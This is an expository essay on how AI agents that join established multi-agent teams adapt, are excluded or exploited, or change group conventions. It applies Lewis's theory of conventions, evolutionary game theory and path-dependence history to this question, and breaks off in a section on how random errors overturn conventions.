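# How newly deployed AI agents fare among established ones

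## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, now usually a language model, works toward a goal in steps, reading messages, running code, calling other software and passing on its results. Companies often run several agents together. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for instance, studies teams in which each agent has a role, set by standing instructions called a system prompt, and tools, including one for messaging its teammates. Developers release new models every few months, so the membership of such groups keeps changing, and a new agent often joins agents that already have their own ways of working. It may adopt those ways, or do badly without them. The established agents may take advantage of the newcomer, or may change their own habits.

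Suppose a company has three agents that handle refunds and share a log, which each reads before acting. After some months, they all write amounts in cents. The agent that checks the order also writes to the customer, though no instruction assigns it that job. When one of them enters "I will take this case" in the log, the others leave the case alone. The company then adds a fourth agent built on a newer model. It writes amounts in dollars, sends letters to customers who have already had one, and enters "I will take this case" to mean that it expects to take the case but might not. Refunds can then go wrong even though none of these habits is a fault in itself and the new model may well be more capable than the other three.

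*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small laboratory version of this situation. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 agents to solve mathematics and reasoning problems by taking turns on a shared text. After twenty stages of training, they replaced the smallest agent with one from the next generation, Qwen3. The two generations could differ in their default system prompts, in whether they wrote out their reasoning between special tags, and in how they formatted calls to tools. Because the agents share a text, these details are part of what every teammate reads, even if an engineer might consider them outside the task.

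Replacements of this kind are common. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In it, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a running AI system within the past year, and 70% of those said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering. The survey covered the application around the model but not other agents, so it is useful for estimating how often companies replace models but provides little information about what a new agent encounters in a group.

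*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a proposal for checking upgrades before they go live, distinguishes interface compatibility from behavioural compatibility. In the refund case, a small adapter that converts dollars to cents would fix the interface, which is the narrowly technical part of the problem. The duplicate letters and dropped cases would remain, because they come from what the other agents have learned to rely on.

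### Coordination problems and conventions

Two agents exchange amounts, each writing in either cents or dollars, and the exchange succeeds only if both use the same unit. In the table, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner writes cents | Partner writes dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent writes cents** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent writes dollars** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

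The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same numbers for two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants and do not care which.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called such situations coordination problems. Two or more agents each have to choose, their interests mostly coincide, and at least two combinations of choices are what he called proper coordination equilibria. A combination is an equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. It is proper if any agent that made such a change would be strictly worse off, and it is a coordination equilibrium if no agent would gain from a change by any single agent, itself or another. Both agents using cents is a proper coordination equilibrium, and so is both using dollars. The payoffs therefore do not determine which unit to use, and an agent's right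 choice depends on what its partner will do.

How sure an agent must be of its partner's choice depends on the payoffs. If the partner writes cents with probability *p*, then writing cents earns *p* on average and writing dollars earns 1 − *p*, so cents is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. In one of Lewis's examples, the first option earns 3 if both agents choose it, but an agent that chooses it alone loses 26. The second option earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The first option is then better only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which requires *p* above 0.9. A newcomer that is 80% sure the local habit is the first option would still do better choosing the second.

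A convention is an established solution to a recurring coordination problem. On Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. Past conformity gives each member a reason to expect more of it, and that expectation gives each a reason to conform again. The practice can begin in any way, including by luck. The alternatives need not be equally good, as long as each member would follow another practice if the rest did.

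Words like "expect" and "prefer" may seem to attribute too much thought to software, and some philosophers think they attribute too much even to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Tyler Burge's objection that Lewis credits the parties to a convention with more understanding of it than they need. For AI agents, a minimal reading is enough. An agent's preference is its pattern of payoffs, and its expectation shows in its behaviour, since an agent that follows a convention would act differently if its partners did. This matters when all the agents are copies of one model. Three copies may write amounts in cents only because their training data was full of cents, and would continue to do so among agents that write dollars. The copies share a habit, but we would have to change their partners to find out whether they also have a convention.

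Conventions can also assign different actions to different agents, as the refund team's division of labour does. Lewis describes four campers who agree to look for firewood in four different directions so that no two cover the same ground. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, but each still goes in his usual direction because none of the others search there.

### What can happen to an entrant

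An incumbent is an agent already active in a population when another arrives. An entrant, or newcomer, is an agent that joins after the population's habits have formed. These terms refer only to order of arrival, so an older model that joins a group of newer ones is the entrant.

Suppose nine incumbents write cents and one entrant writes dollars, every pair meets equally often, and the payoffs are those in the table. Before the entrant arrives, each incumbent averages 1 per meeting. Just afterward, the entrant averages 0 and each incumbent averages 8/9, or about 0.89, because it matches eight of its nine partners. Four outcomes can follow.

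The entrant may adapt by switching to cents. Every average then returns to 1, and the loss from its joining is limited to what the group lost before the switch. Lewis's examples include two newcomers of this sort. Thomas, who replaces Morgan as one of the campers, never heard of the agreement but still goes in the direction that the others leave free. And in Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, the original caller rang back by convention. New residents learned this from others or by experience. Similarly, someone can write the convention into an AI agent's instructions, or the agent can learn it from its dealings with the incumbents.

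Exclusion means that the entrant earns less, or that incumbents refuse to deal with it, because it does not fit their conventions or has no record. If the incumbents keep meeting the dollar-writer without adjusting, its average stays at 0 and theirs at 0.89. If they turn it away, their average returns to 1 and the entrant has no meetings to average. A study that reports only payoff per meeting would miss the second case, so studies also need to count meetings. Refusal can also be a deliberate policy. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents in which agents may decline to trade with others to enforce a norm.

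Exploitation occurs when one side gains at the other's expense because of how their strategies interact. It cannot happen in the table above, since the two payoffs in every cell are equal, but it can happen when agents make promises they are able to break. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 2 each, but one who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If cooperating means keeping a promise, an entrant that keeps its promises among incumbents that break theirs will earn 0 while they earn 3. In exploitation, one side earns more than it would if both cooperated and the other earns less, so both payoffs need to be checked. The entrant's low score alone would not distinguish exploitation from exclusion. The entrant can also be the exploiter, if it breaks its promises while incumbents keep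 theirs.

Finally, the entrant may change the population. If the incumbents switch to dollars, everyone earns 1 again, just as they do after the entrant adapts. Final payoffs therefore differ between the two cases only if the new convention has a higher or lower payoff than the old one, so researchers have to record who switched. Theorists call it invasion when an initially rare strategy spreads because it earns more than the established one. Experimenters often look instead for a critical mass, the smallest share of agents that can overturn a convention by keeping to another one whatever their partners do.

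An entrant can have more than one of these outcomes at once. For example, the fourth refund agent might learn within a day to write amounts in cents but never get a case to handle.

### Unfamiliar, outnumbered or late

Most experiments on how agents work with strangers compare two kinds of test. One is self-play, in which an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention and still score well, because they all share it.

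In cross-play, a tester puts together agents that trained separately. A lower score than in self-play shows that the agents used conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) points out that it does not show what those conventions were or where in the task the agents used them.

Neither test measures the order of arrival. The fourth refund agent has different habits from the other three, is outnumbered by them, and arrived last. Researchers often let these conditions vary together, or vary one and draw conclusions about another, even though each can occur without the others.

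Agents are unfamiliar to each other when they learned their habits separately. For example, two agents that trained apart are unfamiliar to each other when they first play Hanabi, the cooperative card game that Fukushima and Puphal use, even though neither is in the minority or arrived after the other.

A group is a minority if it is outnumbered. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) examines how a minority behaviour emerges and persists within a majority, by simulating simple agents that each hold one of two behaviours and update it from what they observe nearby. In these simulations, the minority need not come from elsewhere or arrive after the majority.

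A latecomer is an agent that arrives after others. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studies agents that arrive at shared pages where earlier agents have already written. These latecomers may run on the same model as the earlier agents and may outnumber them.

Order of arrival can matter in itself because, by the time an entrant appears, the incumbents may have learned from one another, built up records, divided the work and filled a log with precedents. If they do not learn, keep no memory and leave nothing for others to read, the order cannot make a difference. An experiment with such partners measures unfamiliarity, even if it describes the agent under test as a newcomer. Research on ad hoc teamwork concerns the design of single agents that can cooperate with teammates they have never met. By definition, those teammates may or may not know one another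 beforehand, as *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) notes. The survey also lists a common objective among the field's assumptions, which excludes most exploitation from its scope.

To isolate the effect of late arrival, an experimenter would keep the same agents in the same proportions and change only the order in which they join. Take five agents built on model X and five on model Y. In one run, the X agents work together until their conventions settle, and then the Y agents join. In another, the Y agents go first. The effect of arriving second rather than first is the difference between what the Y agents earn in the two runs once all ten agents are present. A run in which all ten start together would show how much of that difference is a penalty for coming late and how much is a bonus for coming early. It would also help to add five late X agents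 to five settled X agents, since new arrivals may disturb a working group even when they are built on the same model. The experimenter would also need to track how much practice each agent has had throughout, because late agents have usually had less, and the effect of this can be mistaken for a penalty for lateness.

The experiment by Xie and colleagues comes close to this design and shows how hard it is to get right. Their replacement agent came from another model generation, was outnumbered two to one, and arrived after twenty stages. For comparison, they trained the same new line-up from scratch, so that no agent arrived later than the others. But this reset team had only the remaining training budget, whereas in the other runs the two older members kept what they had learned in the first twenty stages. A gap between the runs could therefore come from the order of arrival or from the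 older members' extra training. *Aligning AI Teams* tests only teams that run on a single model, so its results don't cover mixed groups.

### What theory, experiment and observation can show

A mathematical model can show what follows from a given set of payoffs and a rule for how agents change their behaviour, such as whether dollar-writing could ever spread from a single agent. It can cover populations too large and periods too long for any laboratory experiment. The model does not establish whether real agents have those payoffs and follow that rule.

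Controlled experiments are the best source on causes because they can change one condition and hold the rest constant, but they have to change the right condition. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a group may converge on generous contributions because its members imitate one another, because they share expectations, or because contributing earns favourable treatment. These explanations would produce similar results but lead to different predictions about an entrant. An imitator may copy whatever it sees, while an agent that contributes to earn favourable treatment may stop if it receives none.

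Field observation covers agents working outside the laboratory, with histories that no experimenter wrote. Its weakness is that factors often vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The latest agent to join a community is often also the newest model, with different training and perhaps a different owner. The records may also lack a fact needed to support a causal claim. For example, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* can establish which earlier texts predict what an arriving agent writes, but nobody logged what the agents read.

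## Theory: when a rare newcomer can spread

Suppose dollars are the better unit, so that two agents using dollars earn 1.5 each, while two using cents earn 1 each. A lone agent using dollars among nine using cents still earns 0, because it has no one to match. Whether its habit can spread depends on the payoffs and on how agents, or the people who run them, change what they do. Evolutionary game theory answers this question using one assumption, that behaviour that earns more becomes more common.

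### Payoffs as growth rates

Biologists developed evolutionary game theory in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour without assuming that animals reason about strategy. In classical game theory, a payoff is something a player tries to maximise, but in the evolutionary version it is a growth rate, because animals whose behaviour earns more leave more offspring that behave the same way. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) also describes a cultural interpretation, in which individuals copy others that are doing better, again without needing to understand the game.

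The usual way to write this down is the replicator equation. Let *x* be the share of the population that uses some strategy, *π* the average payoff of that strategy, and *m* the average payoff in the whole population. Then

rate of change of *x* = *x*(*π* − *m*)

A strategy gains share when it earns more than the average and loses share when it earns less. Because of the *x* outside the bracket, a strategy's growth is proportional to how common it already is, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero until somebody introduces it.

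With two strategies, the outcome depends on four payoffs. Residents earn *d* from each other and *c* from newcomers. Newcomers earn *b* from residents and *a* from each other. While newcomers are very rare, almost every meeting is with a resident, so they spread only if *b* is greater than *d*. As they become common, the comparison between *a* and *c* matters more. Newcomers replace the residents if they earn more in both comparisons, and die out from any starting share if they earn less in both.

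If *b* exceeds *d* but *a* is less than *c*, newcomers do better than established agents only while they are rare, and the population settles into a mixture of the two. Dividing up work can have this structure, since an agent that takes a job nobody else is doing gets a higher payoff than one that duplicates another agent's work. If *b* is less than *d* but *a* exceeds *c*, newcomers do worse than established agents while rare and better once common, as in coordination problems.

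In the example, *a* is 1.5, *d* is 1, and the two mismatch payoffs are 0. Let *x* be the share of agents that write dollars, and let agents meet at random. A dollar-writer then earns 1.5*x* on average, and a cents-writer earns 1 − *x*. Dollar-writers earn more when 1.5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, that is, when *x* is above 0.4. At a share of 10%, they earn 0.15 against 0.9 for cents-writers, and their share shrinks. At 50%, they earn 0.75 against 0.5, and their share grows. Every agent would earn 50% more if the whole population switched from cents to dollars, but a group of dollar-writing newcomers that starts below 40% still disappears.

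Traulsen and Hauert give the general formula for the threshold as (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*). For Lewis's example with the risky option, the threshold is 0.9. This matches the certainty an agent needed in that example because, under random matching, the chance that the next partner follows a convention equals the share of agents who follow it.

### When an established strategy keeps newcomers out

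According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, and an article with George Price brought it into wide circulation a year later. Roughly, it is a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses it. In that article, Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, defined it by two conditions. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual using strategy I when its opponent uses J. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

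- E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) equals E(J, I), and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J).

The first condition covers newcomers that do worse against residents than residents do against each other, and the second covers newcomers that do equally well. The latter are at no disadvantage while they are rare, so their numbers can drift upward by chance until they begin to meet each other. The outcome then depends on whether residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. Both conventions in the units example are stable by the first condition, because an agent that departs from either earns 0. Stability therefore doesn't show that a convention is the better one.

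Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals often fight by harmless rules, as male snakes of many species do when they wrestle without using their fangs. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A Hawk always fights dangerously, and in a population of Hawks the average payoff is −19.5 because injuries are common. A Mouse retreats as soon as its opponent turns dangerous and earns 19.5 against Hawks, so Mice can invade. A Retaliator fights by the rules but fights dangerously when its opponent does. Retaliators earn 29.0 from each other, while a Hawk among them earns −18.1.

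"The Logic of Animal Conflict" counted Retaliator as stable, while noting that a Mouse does equally well against it. Retaliator narrowly fails the paper's own second condition, because Retaliators earn 29.0 from Mice, the same as Mice earn from each other. Mice can therefore drift into the population. Their presence helps another strategy, the Prober-Retaliator, which occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent does not hit back. It earns 26.9 against Retaliators and 56.7 against Mice. Once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, it earns more than the Retaliators' 29.0 and replaces them as the main type. A harmless entrant can thus go unnoticed and still make the population easier for a later, exploitative entrant to invade.

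### Newcomers that meet one another

Rare newcomers can do much better when they often meet their own kind, and the standard demonstration uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If the game lasts only one round, cooperating newcomers cannot spread among defectors, because they earn 0 against defectors while defectors earn 1 against each other.

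Each pair now plays again with probability 0.9 after every round, so a meeting lasts ten rounds on average. The newcomers play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. The total payoffs per meeting are as follows.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection earns** | 14 | 10 |

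Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round, then defects too and earns 1 in each of the nine further rounds expected, for a total of 9. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton asked in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) how often tit-for-tat newcomers must meet each other to do better than the defectors around them. If the newcomers are a tiny part of the population, the defectors almost always meet other defectors and earn 10. If a fraction *p* of the newcomers' meetings are with each other, they earn 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5%.

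This 5% is a share of the newcomers' meetings, while the 40% for dollars was a share of the population. The two coincide only if agents meet at random. Under random matching, five tit-for-tat agents in a population of a thousand have only about 0.4% of their meetings with each other, so they earn less than the defectors and die out. If that share rises to 10% while their number stays at five, they earn 11.1 per meeting against roughly 10 for the defectors. In nature, this clustering comes from relatives living near each other. For AI agents, it could come from an operator putting all its new agents in one team instead of placing each in a different team.

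Clustering helps less when the newcomer's problem is a convention. A tiny cluster of dollar-writers earns 1.5*p*, while the cents-writers, who hardly ever meet them, still earn nearly 1. The cluster therefore needs two thirds of its meetings to be internal. This is well above the 40% share that dollar-writers need under random mixing, where mismatches also hurt the cents-writers and reduce their earnings to 0.6. Tit-for-tat agents need only 5% of their meetings to be internal because they lose little in a failed meeting compared with what they can gain. They give up 1 out of 10 when they meet a defector and gain 20 when they meet their own kind, while a dollar-writer gives up everything in a mismatch for a possible gain of one half.

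### The secret handshake

Newcomers could also do without clusters by recognising each other and following the local convention with everyone else. The economist Arthur Robson introduced such a strategy, known as the secret handshake, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). The newcomer sends a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and checks whether its partner sends it too. If the partner does, both play the better convention; otherwise the newcomer plays the old one.

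In the units example, a handshaker earns 1 from every cents-writer and 1.5 from every other handshaker, while a cents-writer earns 1 from everybody. A handshaker therefore never earns less than a cents-writer, and it earns more as soon as there is a second handshaker to meet, so the 40% threshold no longer applies. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the incumbents must either not see the signal or gain nothing from seeing it. The newcomers must also know the old convention well enough to follow it, which the dollar-writer in the refund team did not.

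Handshakers are vulnerable when another strategy can profit by copying their signal. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, handshakers cooperate with each other for 3 and defect against everyone else, so they spread among plain defectors, who earn only 1. An imitator that gives the signal but defects anyway earns 5 from each handshaker it meets, more than the 3 that handshakers earn from each other. Imitators therefore spread until no handshakers are left and everyone defects again. Robson found that cooperation in this game could arise for a while but not permanently.

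Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that once imitators have made one signal useless, a new group can arise with a different one, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. In the limit where new strategies appear extremely rarely, they calculated that cooperation occurs half the time on average. The 2001 journal version has a weaker result, that cooperation occurs for some positive fraction of the time. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* compares this use of signals to fashion, where early followers recognise each other by what they wear and move on once everyone is wearing it.

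Imitators can't undermine the handshake this way in a coordination problem. An agent that gives the signal and then writes cents will mismatch with every handshaker and earn 0. The only profitable way to copy a handshaker is to copy its convention as well, which helps the convention spread. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also protects the handshake if handshakers play tit-for-tat with each other, since an imitator that always defects earns 14 from them while they earn 30 from one another. Robson concluded that cooperation seems "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated game.

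*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reports the same difference between games in simulations where signals reduce the sender's payoff and have no fixed meaning. Each of the 1,800 simulated agents inherits a tendency to send some of a hundred signals, and a rule for whether to cooperate on seeing each one. With the one-shot payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation survived but defection was more common, and in most meetings one agent cooperated while the other defected. When a signal won cooperation, exploiters soon began using it, and agents shifted to other signals. With the payoffs of a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual cooperation yields 5 and defecting against a cooperator only 3, nearly everyone came to cooperate, and the population settled on a narrow range of signals that reduced the sender's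 payoff only slightly.

They also placed 1,600 agents on a grid, where each met only its four neighbours and successful strategies spread locally. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose substantially. Neighbours tended to interpret common local signals the same way, so clustering and recognition reinforced each other.

Copies of an AI model might recognise one another without a designed signal, perhaps by how they format tool calls, which may differ between the two Qwen generations. A handshake also requires them to treat each other differently from other agents, which they can only do if they deal with each partner separately. They can't do this through the refund team's log, because every reader sees the same entry.

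### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out, but a team of ten agents is too small for that. One operator may switch models after a bad week or copy a neighbour that was just lucky, and a few such accidents can push a convention past its threshold. Theorists therefore calculate the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting with one user eventually spreads to the whole group.

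If a lone newcomer makes no difference to payoffs, each of the *N* agents is equally likely to be the one whose strategy all agents eventually use, so the newcomer's chance of taking over is 1/*N*, or 10% in a team of ten. Selection favours a newcomer's takeover if its chance is higher than this 1/*N* benchmark and opposes it if the chance is lower.

To go further, the theory needs a rule for copying. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used one based on the Fermi function from physics. At each step, chance picks two agents, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

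1 / (1 + e^(−*β*Δ))

Here Δ is the second agent's payoff minus the first's, e is the constant 2.718…, and *β* is the intensity of selection, which sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At *β* = 0, the probability of copying is one half whatever the payoffs. At *β* = 1, an agent copies another that earns 0.89 more about 71% of the time, and one that earns 0.89 less about 29% of the time. As *β* becomes very large, agents copy only those that earn more.

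The number of newcomers can now rise or fall by one at each step. Let *D*ⱼ be the newcomers' average payoff minus the residents' when there are *j* newcomers, and let *γ*ⱼ be the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise. Under the Fermi rule, *γ*ⱼ = e^(−*βD*ⱼ). The chance of takeover is 0 with no newcomers and 1 when all ten agents are newcomers, so the increases along the way must add up to 1. Each increase turns out to be *γ*ⱼ times the one before it. The first increase is the lone newcomer's own chance, *ρ*, which gives

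*ρ* = 1 / (1 + *γ*₁ + *γ*₁*γ*₂ + … + *γ*₁*γ*₂⋯*γ*₉)

For *N* agents, the last term multiplies *N* − 1 ratios. With ten agents, if payoffs make no difference, every *γ* is 1, the denominator is the sum of ten ones, and the newcomer's chance of taking over is 1/10, as it should be. The chance for a group of *k* newcomers is the sum of the first *k* increases.

For ten agents in the units example, with a payoff of 1.5 for dollars and 1 for cents, the formula gives these chances that the whole team switches to dollars.

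| Dollar-writers at the start | *β* = 0 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | about 1 in 270 million |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 66% | 94% |

A lone newcomer is less likely to spread than a neutral one in both columns where payoffs count. The better convention earns less until enough agents use it, and more after that, so closer attention to payoffs hurts small groups and helps larger ones. By *β* = 10, the result is close to that of the replicator equation, where groups below the threshold fail and groups above it succeed.

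Traulsen and Hauert derive the one-third rule for weak selection. In a large population, a lone newcomer has a better than 1/*N* chance of taking over only if its threshold share is below one third. This is because an invading strategy meets its own kind in about a third of its meetings, averaged over the course of an invasion. Dollars have a threshold of 40%, so they fail the test. To pass, they would need a payoff above 2, which is double the payoff of cents.

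Even so, the better convention spreads more easily. With *β* = 1, a lone cents-writer among nine dollar-writers takes over 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the reverse. If newcomers of both kinds keep appearing for long enough, the population will spend most of its time writing dollars, though that may take a very long time. Fixation is also a poor guide to games in which rare strategies do well. In those games, one strategy must eventually take over any finite population, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the population's size, so an observer would see a mixture.

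### How well the theory fits AI agents

AI operators copy by payoff when they keep or multiply models that perform well and drop those that do not. The mathematics is the same whether a better strategy spreads through offspring or through purchasing decisions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies Fermi imitation to payoffs that commercial language models earned in actual games. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) puts payoffs measured between agents with different instructed personas into the replicator equation. Copying by payoff fits AI less closely than these applications might suggest.

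Operators also choose models by price, and a saving lowers the share a newcomer needs in order to spread. If the dollar-writing model saves its operator 0.25 per meeting, whoever the partner is, it earns 1.5*x* + 0.25, and the share it needs falls from 40% to 30%. A saving can also help a worse convention spread, so a model's spread doesn't show that its way of working with others is better. If a match on the new convention pays only 0.8 but the model saves 0.5, the model spreads from any share above about 28%, and the population ends up doing its joint work less well than before.

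An operator whose contract requires one supplier's model will keep that model until the contract expires, even if it coordinates badly and earns a low payoff. If contracts require five of ten agents to write dollars, the other five each match four of their nine partners and earn 0.44, while the dollar-writers earn 0.67. The remaining operators then have a reason to switch voluntarily. Contracts can therefore push the convention past a threshold that it would almost never have crossed from a single agent.

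A supplier that updates a model can change many agents on the same day, so the theory's usual starting point, a single mutant, is a poor fit. The formula for *k* newcomers handles this better. In the team of ten, at moderate selection, the new version has a 3.2% chance of taking over if one agent is updated and a 66% chance if five are. Models of long-run competition also often assume, as Huynh and colleagues do, that each newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, but with new AI models released every few months, several generations may well be present at once.

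Ownership also matters. The 40% threshold arises because each agent's strategy succeeds or fails according to that agent's own payoff. A company that runs all ten agents can compare payoffs of 1 and 1.5 and switch the whole team at once. It could also refuse to copy an agent that earns more only by exploiting its teammates. Such thresholds are mainly a problem for agents with separate owners, or for a single owner that replaces its agents one at a time and judges each trial separately.

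A more basic problem is that the replicator equation gives every type a fixed strategy and assumes that a copy behaves exactly like the original, whereas an AI agent's habits come partly from its model and partly from its instructions, its memory and the records around it. If a log is full of amounts in cents and a new model follows the examples it reads, replacing the old model may leave that convention intact. Two copies of one model may also follow different conventions in two companies. Treating each model as one strategy is therefore safer for habits that the model shows everywhere than for habits it picks up where it is deployed.

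Finally, these equations include shares and payoffs but not when agents arrived. A convention used by 10% of agents has the same prospects whether those agents just joined or were there from the start. The theory therefore treats newcomers only as a minority, and incumbents have an advantage only because there are more of them. Modeling any advantage from arriving first requires assumptions that the basic model leaves out.

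## Theory: why conventions last and strangers are distrusted

Coming first can give a convention a lasting advantage if early use leaves something behind that makes it more valuable to agents that arrive later. A new agent can also be at a disadvantage because it has no track record, even if it knows the local conventions perfectly.

### Increasing returns

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled agents choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more agents adopt it. These increasing returns to adoption can arise because producers learn from experience, or because each new user has more existing users to connect with.

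Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, describes a simple model in which agents arrive one after another, some preferring technology A and others B. An agent's favourite initially pays 10 and the alternative pays 8. Each technology's payoff then rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of it. While the two are about equally common, every agent takes its favourite. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even agents that prefer B earn more with A, so B gets no new users. Which technology wins depends on the order in which the agents happened to arrive.

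An agent that prefers B and arrives when A has 80 adoptions and B has 50 will choose A and earn 16. The first adopters earned only 10, so arriving late does not in itself hurt the agent. But it would have earned 18 if B had been the one with 80, so it loses 2 because the earlier adopters had different preferences.

In a second version, all agents have the same payoffs, and one technology starts badly but improves faster.

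| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| **B pays** | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first agent chooses A because A's payoff is 10 and B's is 4. Each later agent faces a wider gap, because A's payoff has risen and B's has not, so it chooses A too. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, a hundred agents that all choose A earn 1,495 in total, but they would have earned 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

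Records can give a convention among AI agents this kind of advantage, since each amount recorded in cents makes a shared log more useful to the next agent that works in cents. Replacing equipment piece by piece has a similar effect, as railways show. The most common track gauge in the world comes from a coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. None of the original equipment is still in use, Puffert notes, but railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. Similarly, when a company replaces its agents one at a time, their conventions can outlast every agent that started them.

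### The dispute over inferior conventions

Few dispute that conventions persist, but economists disagree about whether people get stuck with bad ones. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that people who can see a better option have a reason to act on it. In the second table, for instance, a company that owned B could pay early adopters to use it. It would have to pay the first one 6 and each later one slightly less, until B had twenty users and matched an untried A. The payments would total about 63. After ninety adoptions B would be worth 21 more than an untried A, so the company could raise its price and recover the money. Arthur's bad outcome requires that nobody owns the technologies and that agents do not look ahead.

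Liebowitz and Margolis therefore distinguished three kinds of path dependence. In the first, an early accident does no harm. In the second, people later discover that another choice would have been better. In the third, which they call third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option and could have reached it, but did not take it. They considered only this third kind a real failure, and they doubted that anyone had documented an example.

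The best-known candidate was the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach it first, and then kept out the better Dvorak layout. He repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak would recover the cost within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind such claims were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert reports a later estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that retraining would still cost more than it gained. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that an early lead can last, but poor evidence that it can do much damage. The video format VHS is no better an example, since Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Betamax, the rival it defeated, was not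 better for consumers.

David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, so a shortage of proven failures does not refute the theory. Puffert adds that the people in these cases usually could not foresee which option would prove better. Early railway builders who chose different gauges, for example, often expected to serve only local traffic. Both points seem logically sound to me, but they also imply that the theory explains why a convention lasts without giving much reason to expect it to be far worse than the alternatives.

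Puffert's strongest example of a costly outcome is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. One historian defended the wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott later found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. He estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The old wagons lasted because the collieries owned many of them, regulations protected the collieries' rights, and a railway would have saved little until most of the wagons had changed. They were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Liebowitz and Margolis may still not accept this example, because Scott did not work out whether the gains would have justified the cost of changing the institutions.

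AI agents with separate owners could face the coal-wagon problem, since each owner would pay to switch but the benefits would depend on whether the others switched too. A supplier whose model has the better convention built in could most easily offer the subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed. Nobody owns the practice of writing amounts in dollars, so nobody can recover the cost of promoting it alone.

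### How errors overturn conventions

An established convention can also give way by accident. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) added continual random errors to an evolutionary model of a finite population, and Peyton Young published a closely related model the same year. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) describes a version in which each agent has some chance of revising its choice in each period. An agent that revises picks whatever pays best against the others' present choices, without trying to predict their next ones, but occasionally it errs and does something else. These errors can represent slips, experiments, or new players that do not know the history of the game. An entrant that writes dollars because nobody told it about cents makes an error in this sense.

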